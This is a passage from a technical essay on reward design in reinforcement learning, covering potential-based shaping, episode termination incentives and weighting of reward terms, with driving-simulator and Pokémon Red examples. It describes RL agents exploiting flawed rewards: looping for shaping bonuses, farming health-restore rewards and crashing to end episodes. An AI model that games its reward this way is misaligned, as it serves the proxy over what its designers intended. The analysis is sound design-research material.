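The gains and losses don't cancel completely, because each loss comes one step after the matching gain and so counts for slightly less. The remaining half point is too small to draw the agent away from a goal worth 10, but it can matter when the agent has nothing better to do. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the path beyond the first step, and each step carries a fuel penalty of 0.002. Standing still earns 0. The agent shuttles back and forth forever instead, because that earns 0.5 in hints and loses only 0.2 to fuel, for a net reward of 0.3.

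To get rid of the half point, the charge for going back must be slightly larger than the payment for going forward. The designers give each position a score Φ, called its potential, and pay

F = 0.99 Φ(next) − Φ(current)

In a two-step loop, the agent moves from a state where Φ = 0 to one where Φ = 1, then back. The step forward gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. The step back gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. The shaping rewards add up to exactly 0, however often the agent repeats the loop.

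| Hint | Straight to the goal | Back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 0 |
| 1 forward, 0 back | 14.5 | 50.3 |
| 1 forward, −1 back | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 Φ(next) − Φ(current) | 9.6 | 0 |

For the last row, Φ is the number of steps covered so far, from 0 to 4, and is 0 at the goal. The hint then adds between 0.96 and 0.99 to the reward for each of the first four steps. A penalty on the last step cancels these bonuses, so both returns are the same as with no hint.

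### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell showed that this works in general. Write s for the current state and s′ for the next one, with γ as before. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add to the true reward R the hint

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policies under R + F are then exactly the best policies under R. The name for this method is potential-based shaping.

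To prove it, take any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up its discounted hints:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on down the line. After n steps only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows, because γ is less than 1. The discounted hints therefore add up to −Φ(s₀) on every trajectory. The agent can't choose where it starts, so the hints change every policy's return by the same amount and don't affect how the policies rank.

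Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that the shift in return is the same for bad policies as for good ones. A policy that falls slightly short of the best return under the shaped reward therefore falls short by the same amount under the true reward. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

A single step can still earn points. The potential works like height on a map, so climbing earns points, descending loses them, and a walk that returns to its starting point has climbed exactly as much as it has descended. The formula includes γ to account for discounting, and this must be the same γ that the learner uses, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The hint of 1 forward and −1 back is the potential formula with γ = 1, but the learner's γ is 0.99, and this mismatch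 produces the stray half point.

The idea had a forerunner. *Reward Shaping*, a page of online course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975. Ng and his co-authors also proved a partial converse, the "necessity" half of the theorem, which people often read as stronger than it is. Take a hint that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and that doesn't have the potential form. Then there is some environment, with some true reward, in which adding the hint makes a worse policy look best. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless, but that isn't a hint.)

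Such a hint may still be harmless in the designer's own environment. If a ratchet stopped the agent in the five-step example from moving back, the original bonus of 1 per step would be safe, because no loop would exist, but the designer would have to know about the ratchet. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the complete set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, which is larger than the set that is safe in every environment. To use the additional changes, a designer needs to know how the environment behaves, and nobody knows that very well for real traffic.

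### Zero at the end

In a task that ends after n steps, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't vanish. It depends on the agent's final state, and so on the agent's actions.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore prefers the exit with no true reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically any discount factor in use.

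Grześ had earlier suggested giving no hint on the last step. That fails because the sum of the hints then ends one state earlier, where the same problem can arise. He later proposed setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, so that the hint on the last step subtracts what the earlier hints added.

The potential must also be 0 when a time limit ends the episode. If time runs out while a car is halfway down the street, that position needs a potential of 0 in that episode, although it keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue. This is easy to get wrong in software, since the code that computes the hint may not receive a signal that another part of the program is about to end the episode. A positive potential at the goal can cause problems even when there is only one goal. With γ below 1, that potential is worth more the sooner the agent gets there, so it rewards haste even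 though the true reward may not.

Replacing the lane bonus with a potential corrects the ranking in the street example. With the bonus and γ = 0.99, the parked car scored 22.6 and the car that arrived scored 13.9. Suppose the designers replace the bonus with a potential of 0.5 in the middle of the lane and 0 elsewhere and at the end of the episode. Both cars start in the middle of the lane, so the potential lowers each car's total by 0.5. The car that arrives now scores 8.6 and the parked car scores −0.5.

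### A hint as a first guess

Many learning programs keep a table of estimates. Q(s, a) is the return the program expects after taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program corrects the estimate after each step by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward it just received and "max" picks the best-looking action in the next state.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives the hints. The other receives none, but its estimates start out higher by Φ(s) in each state s. The errors they compute are

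with hints: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

with a head start: r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same expression in both cases. If both learners have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, and the gap between their tables stays at Φ(s). The gap is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect a learner that chooses by comparing actions, as nearly all common methods do.

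A potential is therefore an initial guess about which states are good, and experience gradually overrides it. This is probably a more intuitive way to understand the theorem than the proof. The bicycle agent, however, received its bonus for riding towards the goal again on every lap, so no amount of experience would have overridden it.

Wiewiora concluded that someone with a small table should fill in the starting values instead of using hints. This is harder in large problems, because a neural network has no table entries to fill in, and training it on one state changes its estimates for others. He also warned that if the starting estimates are too low, a learner can need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. A bad potential can slow learning in the same way, even though it doesn't change the best policy.

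### Potentials that change during training

Designers sometimes want the hint to improve as the agent learns. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), for instance, uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to invent one.

Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if the hint uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent was there:

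F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s and t′ the time it arrived in s′. The proof relies on the same cancellation as before. Each potential is added once when the agent arrives in a state and subtracted once when it leaves, and the two amounts match because both use the potential at the time of arrival. Φ does not have to converge. However, the method is no longer equivalent to choosing starting values, because those can't reflect later changes in Φ.

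Modern training software often stores past steps and learns from them many times, which can break the match without anyone noticing. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against keeping the old potential for the state the agent left while recomputing the one for the state it entered, because the terms then no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential makes the ordinary theorem apply again at that moment. But the potential soon changes again, so the learner faces a series of slightly different problems, and no proof covers how well it learns across them.

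The guarantee is also weaker when several agents learn at once. Devlin and Kudenko explain that potential-based hints preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. But when there are several equilibria, the hints can change which one the agents reach. Two fleets of cars, for example, might settle on a worse way of sharing a junction than they would have without the hints.

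### A wrong true reward stays wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under R, including any mistakes in that ranking. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. That fairly reflects what people wanted from the game, but the agent's reward had no separate term for finishing the race. If OpenAI had kept the score as R and added a potential for progress around the course, the agent might have reached the finish line sooner, but circling in the lagoon would still have been the better policy. If OpenAI had instead turned the target points into a potential, they would no longer have affected the ranking, and all policies would have ranked equally because there was no other reward. Either way, OpenAI would still have needed to add a reward for finishing.

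The same cancellation can remove a penalty that people want to keep. Each of the five terms in the CARLA driving reward measures a change since the previous step, which is the potential formula with γ = 1 and no reset at the end. Without discounting, the penalties for overlapping the sidewalk add up to the overlap at the end of the drive minus the overlap at the start. A car that spends a minute on the sidewalk and returns to the road before the episode ends therefore gets no net penalty for that minute. The damage penalty doesn't cancel this way, but only because damage isn't reversed during the drive.

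So a designer has to sort the terms into outcomes and hints before using the theorem, and give the potential form only to the hints. Sorting is the hard part for a term such as keeping to the right-hand lane, whose status depends on local law, and the theorem doesn't help with it.

### Choosing the size of a potential

Any Φ is safe, but some are far more useful than others. The ideal potential for a state is the best true return available from it. With that choice, the best action in every state has an average reward, including the shaping term, of exactly 0. Every other action has a lower average, so the agent hardly has to look ahead. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train an agent, so Ng, Harada and Russell suggested rough estimates based on distance or on the number of subgoals completed. In one of their grid worlds, each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds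 80% of the time, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at why a sensible potential can still fail to help. Imagine a car 300 metres down a long road, with the metres covered as its potential and γ = 0.99. Driving one metre further pays

0.99 × 301 − 300 = −2.01

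Standing still pays −3 and reversing a metre pays −3.99, so the order is right. But if all the learner's estimates start at 0, the first metre forward looks like a mistake, and the learner turns to actions it hasn't tried yet. With a positive potential, a step forward earns a positive hint only if it raises the potential by more than

(1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s)

which here is about 3 metres.

Scaling the potential up doesn't solve this, since the threshold grows along with it. Müller and Kudenko also show that the potential should stay between 0 and the value of the goal when estimates start at 0 and there is no other reward along the way. In the five-step example, the last step subtracts 4 points and adds 10, for a net gain of 6. If the goal were worth only 1, the agent's first arrival would produce a net loss of 3. Reaching the goal would still be the best policy, but the agent would have to learn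 that despite the initial loss.

Their proposal is to shift the potential by a constant. Adding b/(γ − 1) to every potential except the final ones adds b to every hint except the last. They set b to cancel the mismatch between the learner's starting estimates Q₀ and the usual reward per step r:

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

In theory the shift doesn't change which policy is best, but in the experiments it often determined whether the agent learned the task within the time allowed. One experiment used a grid where only the goal gave a reward and the potential was a perfect guide to it. For each of three starting estimates, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. The formula also worked with a neural network, though less precisely. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed, with a penalty of 1 per step. If the starting estimates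 are near 0, the formula gives b = 1, and that shift produced the best policies. The only other shift that reliably solved the task was b = 0.

The shift can also lead agents into loops. In a version of the grid where each step gave a reward of −1, with γ = 0.95 and estimates starting at 0, the right shift was −20 for every potential except the final ones. Ending an episode then earned about 20 points, whether the agent reached the goal or ran out of time. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but others got stuck going back and forth into a square where an earlier episode had timed out. The reward they were chasing doesn't raise the total return, so by the theorem they would have escaped the loop with unlimited training, but their training budget was limited.

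Bahrpeyma's review concludes more generally that theorems about the best policy don't establish how a neural network will behave during training. Some theory explains when hints speed up learning, but it is incomplete and applies only to particular methods.

### Why designers still use unprotected hints

Thirteen of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used hints, mostly in forms with no such guarantee. Knox and colleagues call much of this naive, and carelessness may explain some of it, but there are also better reasons. A guarantee that protects the true reward is of little use to a designer who is unsure what that reward should be. A penalty on jerky steering takes one line of code, whereas a potential has to express the same advice as a score for states. An ordinary bonus also continues to apply during training, so it can maintain a behaviour that the agent would lose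 if the advice were only a first guess.

The most serious case is exploration. In games where reward is very rare, researchers often give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and these novelty bonuses aren't naturally potential-based. Bahrpeyma notes that people use them even though they know the bonuses can change the best policy, because without them the agent may find no reward at all.

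Converting these bonuses into a safe form has proved harder than expected. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for turning any reward of the usual kind into a potential that also depends on the action and the time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion could change which policy is best. They proposed using the original bonuses instead and gradually reducing them to zero by the end of training. Another approach, which Bahrpeyma describes, subtracts each bonus in full before the episode ends. Some designers give bonuses only when the agent succeeds.

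*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* adjusts the bonus during training so that it can't make an inferior action score higher than a better one. To do this, it uses the learner's estimates to check whether an action looks good under the true reward. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the method kept the benefit of the novelty bonus, while earlier potential-style corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and the method relies on estimates that may be poor early on, when the agent needs the bonus most.

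For robots, potential-based hints may help more with tuning than with learning speed. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared ordinary and potential-based hints for training a simulated humanoid to walk. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but it was much less sensitive to the weights on the hints, so the researchers found it easier to tune.

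## Setting the weights: units, frequency and the end of the episode

On the short street, the weight on arriving is twenty times the weight on lane-keeping. But the lane bonus pays every second and arriving pays only once, so the parked car could collect three times the reward for arriving. To compare two terms, a designer needs their effective weights:

effective weight = weight × typical size of the term × number of times it pays

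Only the weight appears in the formula. A term's typical size depends on its units, and the number of times it applies depends on the length of a time step, what the agent does, and when the episode ends.

### A damage penalty in unknown units

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) gave progress a weight of 1,000 in *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the driving simulator, because they measured distance in kilometres. Knox and colleagues rewrote the weight as 1 per metre, which leaves the reward unchanged. But next to weights of 0.05 on speed and −2 on each overlap, progress looks much more important with a weight of 1,000 than with a weight of 1.

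The weight on collision damage, −0.00002, is harder to interpret. Knox and colleagues list damage as running from 0 to 1. If so, a total wreck subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains by moving 0.02 millimetres. It seems unlikely that anyone intended so small a penalty.

The original paper suggests another explanation. It gives units for distance and speed and a range for each overlap, but it gives neither a unit nor a range for damage. In its description of the simulator, the collision measurement is the "cumulative impact" of collisions, which has no obvious maximum of 1. CARLA's *Measurements*, a documentation page for later versions, gives the unit as kg·m/s, the unit of impulse (mass times change in velocity). CARLA adopted that unit in *release 0.8.0* (2018), four months after the paper, when the developers dropped what they called "strange units".

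The changelog from CARLA doesn't give the earlier collision unit. Centimetres are a reasonable guess, since the game engine underneath the simulator uses them, and release 0.8.1 still had to fix a length that the software was sending in centimetres. The choice matters a great deal. Take a car of 1,500 kg that hits a wall at 36 km/h and stops dead:

| Unit of damage | Damage recorded | Points lost | Same as losing |
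|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a total wreck, 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.02 mm of progress |
| kg·m/s | 15,000 | 0.3 | 30 cm of progress |
| kg·cm/s | 1,500,000 | 30 | 30 m of progress |

CARLA's developers released the trained agent without its training code, so we can't tell from the release which row is right. The tiny penalty in the audit may well be a mistake about units rather than a flaw in the reward. Even so, the penalty in the middle row would be weak. In the same crash, the agent loses 1.8 points through the speed term just because the car slows from 36 km/h to 0.

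Dosovitskiy and colleagues' agent hit a pedestrian only once every 17.8 km in the training town, which they suggested might be due to the large negative reward for such collisions. A better explanation is probably that pedestrians in the simulator try to avoid cars. Hitting a 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h delivers an impulse of roughly 700 kg·m/s, which lowers the reward by 0.014 points if the impulse is calculated in metres, or 1.4 if in centimetres. The same agent hit another car every 0.58 km, although those collisions would normally bring a far larger penalty.

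### Charging for a moment or for a minute

The CARLA reward gives back its 2-point sidewalk penalty when the car leaves the sidewalk, so a long stay is penalised little more than a short one. The length of the stay matters only because discounting makes points given back later worth less. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which the paper's first author thinks he used, ten seconds on the sidewalk reduce the total discounted reward by 1.27 points. An hour reduces it by 2 points, equal to the reward for two metres of progress.

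The paper's evaluation counted violations differently from the reward. It limited each violation to two seconds, so a car that stayed on the sidewalk for ten seconds committed five. By that count, the agent drove on the sidewalk once every 0.75 km in the training town and in the opposite lane once every 0.18 km. An agent trained to imitate human and automated drivers averaged 12.9 km and 33.4 km between the same violations. A reward that penalizes the agent for entering the sidewalk or the opposite lane gives it little reason to leave, but the reward can't explain the whole difference. The agent also had little training by the standards of the field and reached its destination in only 7% of these trials.

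The speed term works the same way. It adds points when the car speeds up and subtracts them when it slows down, so its total over a trip is 0.05 times the final speed. A car that finishes at 40 km/h gets 2 points, whether it drove at 40 throughout or drove slowly until the last moment. The average navigation trip in the training town was 770 metres, so it received 770 points for progress.

A designer could instead penalize every step on the sidewalk, but would then have to change the weight too. CIRL, the later system trained in CARLA, gives the same penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian and for overlapping the sidewalk. The collision penalty applies once, because a collision ends the episode, while the overlap penalty, as Knox and colleagues give it, applies on every step of a tenth of a second. One second on the sidewalk therefore loses 1,000 points, or 651 with CIRL's discount factor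 of 0.9. A crash also forfeits future reward for speed, worth about 300 points to a car doing 30 km/h, for a total loss of about 400. A car that has to choose between hitting a pedestrian and swerving onto an empty sidewalk for a second would score higher by hitting the pedestrian.

The step length is therefore as much a part of the specification as the weights are. If a team halves the step to make the steering smoother, the total from each per-step term doubles over the same driving time, while the terms for arriving and crashing stay the same.

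Two terms can also cancel. Min, Kim and Huh (2019) designed a reward, which Knox and colleagues describe, that gives 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle and −0.25 for changing lanes. A car that pulls out, overtakes and returns to its lane changes lanes twice and earns

0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0

These two terms add up to zero over an ordinary overtake, although the list of terms seems to encourage overtaking. A car that overtakes and does not move back receives 0.25, and one that passes two vehicles before moving back receives 0.5. The designers may have intended some of this, but readers can see it only by adding up the terms for a whole manoeuvre.

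These two numbers may not matter much, however, because the same reward includes (v − 40)/40 on every frame, where v is the speed in km/h and ranges from 40 to 80. A car at top speed earns 1 point per frame, so the overtaking bonus equals half a frame at that speed and the collision penalty of 10 equals ten frames. If a slow vehicle holds the car back, the speed term gives it a much stronger incentive to overtake than the bonus does. The first author told Knox and colleagues that he didn't know how long a frame lasted in simulated time, so these figures can't be converted into seconds.

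### The end of the episode as a hidden term

An agent receives no rewards or penalties after an episode ends. Ending the episode therefore raises the agent's total reward if the remaining steps would have brought net penalties, and lowers it if they would have brought net rewards, even though the reward formula has no term for this effect.

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) used a driving reward with −0.1 for every step, to encourage the car to hurry, and −10 for a collision, which ends the episode. A car that is stuck and has no prospect of earning any other reward loses 0.1n by waiting n more steps, so crashing is the better choice if more than 100 steps remain, which is ten seconds at ten steps per second.

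With discounting, waiting n steps costs

0.1 × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.99 per step, the total discounted penalty for waiting never exceeds 10, and the car has no reason to crash. But according to Knox and colleagues, the car in this system made a decision only every four steps, and the discount applied once per decision. Each decision to wait then adds a penalty of 0.4, the total can approach 40, and crashing becomes the better choice when more than 11.6 seconds remain. Episodes lasted up to 50 seconds. The car also earned reward for moving at a moderate speed, so it had good reason not to crash on an open road. The danger arises when the agent can't make progress or hasn't yet learned how.

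The intersection reward with −0.01 per step and −10 for a collision avoids the problem of an agent crashing to escape the step penalty. Its longest episodes last 300 steps, so an agent loses at most 3 points by waiting, compared with 10 by crashing. To rule out this escape, a designer has to compare the crash penalty with the step penalty multiplied by the longest possible wait.

highway-env, a library of simulated driving tasks, takes a more drastic approach. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and forbids negative ones, since they might lead an agent to crash in order to end the episode early. This works where the only way to end an episode early is to crash. Where arriving also ends it, positive rewards on every step can produce the opposite fault.

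*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among common reward terms a small bonus for each time step without a collision. Such a bonus makes the agent want a long episode. Without discounting, a car that is about to reach its destination does best to wait outside until just before the time limit and then go in, because it collects every bonus and the reward for arriving as well. This holds however small the bonus is. With discounting, waiting one step gains the bonus b and reduces the value of the arrival reward A by (1 − γ)A, so the car waits if

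b > (1 − γ)A

For an arrival reward of 10 and γ = 0.99, any bonus above 0.1 per step keeps the car outside for good.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step can change the ranking of policies in one task but not in another. A highway reward by Huegle and colleagues (2019) gives the car 1 point on every step, but the task never ends, so every policy receives the same amount from this term and the ranking doesn't change. In a simulator where crashes end the episode, the same formula would reward the car for surviving longer.

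Losing future reward when an episode ends can also help deter crashes. The reward in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) gives up to 1 point per step for good driving and only −1 when an episode ends badly. With γ = 0.99, a car that drives perfectly would earn about 100 points in discounted future reward, so a crash lowers its return by about 101. Standing still without a reason also ends the episode, which stops the car from collecting points while parked. The CARLA agent probably benefited from a similar effect. At 20 km/h, its future progress was worth about 55 points, and it lost them all in a crash, whatever the unit of damage was.

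This protection is weakest when the agent drives badly, which is when it is most needed. The agent's expected future reward is then low, so it loses little if the episode ends.

Designers can at least make the reward for ending an episode visible by writing it as a separate part of the sum, as *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* does in the documentation for MetaDrive, another driving simulator. Training software can also record that an episode stopped without assuming that no rewards or penalties would have followed. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this when a car gets stuck after a collision. The agent still estimates the value of the stuck position as if the drive had continued, so it can't escape later penalties by getting stuck.

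Raising the crash penalty can stop the car from driving at all. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that, with excessive penalties, the car tends to wait until the episode ends. The paper's reward function subtracts 200 for a collision and adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step, so 25 steps at the desired speed of 8 m/s offset one collision.

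*Generative Planning* limits the collision penalty to 20 points or half the reward earned so far in the episode, whichever is less. This presumably keeps agents from becoming too cautious early in training, but it also means that a crash at the start of a drive carries no penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, so that the final agent trains on the reward the designers want.

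### Measured exploits in Pokémon Red

Most of the calculations so far concern what an agent would gain by misbehaving. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, measured what agents did when the researchers changed one term at a time. In this 1996 Game Boy game, the player walks through a large world, collects creatures called Pokémon and trains them in battles. The agent saw the screen and some game data, and pressed one button per step. The reward was a sum of four terms:

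- 2 points for each event, such as winning an important battle or completing part of a quest
- 0.005 for each new map position visited
- 2.5 times the fraction of health restored to each Pokémon
- 0.5 per level gained by the team, falling to an eighth of a point per level once the levels add up to more than 22

Each episode began with a budget of 10,240 steps, and each event added 2,048 more. The researchers trained each version five times and tracked seven milestones, including reaching Cerulean City and defeating Brock, the first major opponent.

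The weight on events is 400 times the weight on new positions. The baseline agent, which started with the Pokémon Squirtle, visited 4,275 positions on average, worth about 21 points. It finished with 52 events, but an agent that barely left its starting point still had 13, so the game had probably recorded those before play began. The remaining 39 or so were worth about 77 points, less than four times the reward from exploration.

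Pleines and colleagues next multiplied the exploration weight by ten, and the share of episodes in which the agent beat Brock fell from 99% to 4%. The agent explored almost exclusively and avoided battles and menus, which use up steps. When they removed the exploration term, the agent reached no milestones.

The agent with the larger exploration weight explored less than the baseline, visiting only 3,284 positions. It completed fewer events, so it had fewer steps in which to explore. Scored with the larger weight, the baseline agent would have earned about 214 points for exploration alone, compared with 164 for the agent that trained on it. Over a whole episode, the agent with the larger weight therefore did worse by its own reward. The likely reason is the discount factor of 0.997, which puts most of the weight on rewards in the next 333 steps or so. Over that span, walking to new places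 earns more reward than fighting.

The health term produced a more straightforward exploit. It rewarded gaining health but did not penalize losing it, like the bicycle reward for riding towards the goal. An agent that started with Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Zubat's attack drained Bulbasaur's health and Bulbasaur's attack drained it back, so the battle could go on almost forever, and the agent earned a reward each time Bulbasaur regained health. The agent went to a Pokémon Center before Bulbasaur fainted and earned another reward for healing there. It healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 13 for the baseline, and never reached Cerulean City. Without the health term, Bulbasaur agents got there 26% of the time.

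In other versions, the agent earned the same reward a different way in at least one run in five. It fought wild Pokémon near its home town and went back to the player's mother to be healed.

Removing the term also had drawbacks. The Squirtle agent almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, and its success rate against Misty, the second major opponent, fell from 27% to 7%. Pleines and colleagues conclude that removing the health term generally reduces performance, because a defeated player restarts at the last Center visited and these agents had to walk back from the start. But their results were mixed. Without the term, the Squirtle agent reached Cerulean City slightly more often, 91% against 85%, and an agent that started with Charmander improved from 53% to 88%. Each version had five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so small changes are weak evidence.

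The level term may have been unnecessary. The agent reached an average of 4.6 milestones without it and 4.2 with it, and its strongest Pokémon ended at almost the same level either way. Many events are battles, and winning battles raises levels anyway.

When the agent could choose its first Pokémon, it consistently picked Charmander, which was one step closer than Squirtle, the best choice against Brock. Because of the discount factor, a one-step delay reduced the value of the 2-point reward for choosing by 0.3%, or 0.006 points. Brock was more than 3,000 steps away, so the 2 points for beating him were discounted to about 0.0002. Saving one step was therefore worth more to the agent than beating Brock, even though no reward term measured speed.

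*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports that agents trained on the game still often fall into repeating actions, using menus pointlessly or wandering. The system it describes adds several layers of protection against loops and targets only the opening tasks, up to the first battle with a rival.

### Normalising, pricing and asking

One way to choose weights is to put every term on the same scale first, for instance by dividing it by its range. highway-env does this with speed:

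(v − lowest speed) / (highest speed − lowest speed)

The result runs from 0 to 1 whatever the unit, which would have prevented the confusion over CARLA's damage term. But the values that occur in practice may cover only a small part of a term's range. *Implicit Affordances* scaled its lane-position term to run from 0 in the middle of the lane to −1 at the edge, two metres away. A car 10 centimetres off centre loses only 0.05, before weighting. The agents wobbled around the middle because this earned almost as much reward as driving straight, and the researchers had to add a term for the car's heading.

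Dividing each term by its typical size would help, but that size depends on the agent. A designer who measured healing in the Squirtle agent would have expected 13 heals per episode, about a thirtieth of the Bulbasaur agent's count. Even after normalising, the designer has to decide how much each term matters. If jerky driving and collisions both run from 0 to 1, equal weights treat the jerkiest ride as being as bad as the worst crash.

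Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, so that the terms need no further weights. The reward for a drive is then the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, with outcomes that have no market price valued at what people would pay for them. They knew of no earlier driving system trained this way, but they were surprised by how many prices already exist, including one for the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. This is a price for small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

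If a short cut adds a one in ten million chance of a death, the added risk costs $1.16. If it saves three minutes and passengers value their time at $20 an hour, the time saved is worth $1, so the car should take the longer road.

This method is appealing because people outside the project can check and dispute the prices. But willingness to pay depends partly on ability to pay, so a reward built on each person's own figure would protect rich pedestrians more than poor ones. A single official value avoids this only because a government has decided that it should. Some outcomes, such as a passenger's fear, have no good price. Expressing the reward in money doesn't make learning easier either. Deaths are so rare that an agent might never encounter one in training, and then a penalty of $11.6 million has no effect unless the designers attach part of it to risky situations that do occur.

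Where no price exists, designers can ask people for exchange rates. They might describe a smooth drive of 20 minutes and a faster one with three sudden stops, then shorten the faster drive until the respondent has no preference. If that happens at 17 minutes, each stop is worth one minute, which gives the ratio of the two weights. Knox and colleagues point out that comparing two drives is often easier than scoring each one.

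The answers are still self-reports, with the same weaknesses as passenger surveys. A weighted sum also assumes a fixed rate of exchange between sudden stops and minutes saved, and people may not have one. The same respondent might accept one sudden stop to save a minute but refuse ten stops to save ten, because by then the ride feels dangerous.

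## Predicting which term the agent will pursue

Once designers have chosen the terms and weights, they can often predict what a strong agent will do before they train one. They list the behaviours open to the agent, work out how much reward each term gives each behaviour, and compare the totals.

Write μᵢ for the amount of term i that a policy collects in an average episode, with discounting if the designers use it. The expected return is then

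J = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₙμₙ

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each product wᵢμᵢ is the effective weight of a term under that policy. The weights stay fixed during training, so the agent can increase J only by changing the μs. It gives up some of one term whenever that brings in more weighted reward from another. In practice this means it goes for the term that is cheapest to raise.

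### Two cars and a threshold

Suppose a driving reward gives 1 point per unit of progress and subtracts w points per collision. A careful car makes 100 units of progress per drive and never collides. A fast car makes 130 but averages 0.5 collisions per drive. The careful car's average return is 100 and the fast car's is 130 − 0.5w, so the fast car has the higher return only when w is below 60.

The behaviour therefore jumps at 60. If the designers raise the weight from 10 to 59, the trained car drives as before, and they might conclude that the collision term does nothing. Raising it from 59 to 61 takes the car from one collision every two drives to none. The threshold is 60 because the fast car gains 30 more units of progress per drive than the other car but averages half a collision more, which works out to 60 units per collision.

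Each policy can be drawn as a point on a graph with collisions on one axis and progress on the other. An agent that picks one of two policies at random before each drive lands, on average, somewhere on the straight line between their points, so the achievable points form a filled shape with straight sides. Policies with equal returns also lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. As that line moves across the shape towards higher returns, it last touches the shape at a corner, or along a whole side if two corners tie. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the general version of this picture, for any finite number of states and actions. The corners are deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random.

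Changing a weight tilts the line. The best policy stays at the same corner until the line is parallel to one of the sides, and then the best policy moves to the next corner. If the car can drive at any speed, there may be many corners close together, so the behaviour will change in small steps. Large jumps occur when there are no useful policies between two corners.

*A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) reports one such jump. The agent received separate penalties for time, accelerating forwards and accelerating backwards. In the three runs where the time penalty had a weight of zero, the agent learned to do nothing, which avoids both acceleration penalties.

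The prediction can be wrong if the list of behaviours is incomplete. If the progress term counts distance driven, a stronger agent might discover that it can earn 500 units of progress by circling a roundabout without a collision. Changing the collision weight would then not make the agent return to careful driving.

### A compromise that no weights select

Now add a moderate car, which makes 110 units of progress with 0.25 collisions per drive.

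| Collision weight | Careful | Moderate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 105 | 120 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 60 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 80 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 85 | 80 |

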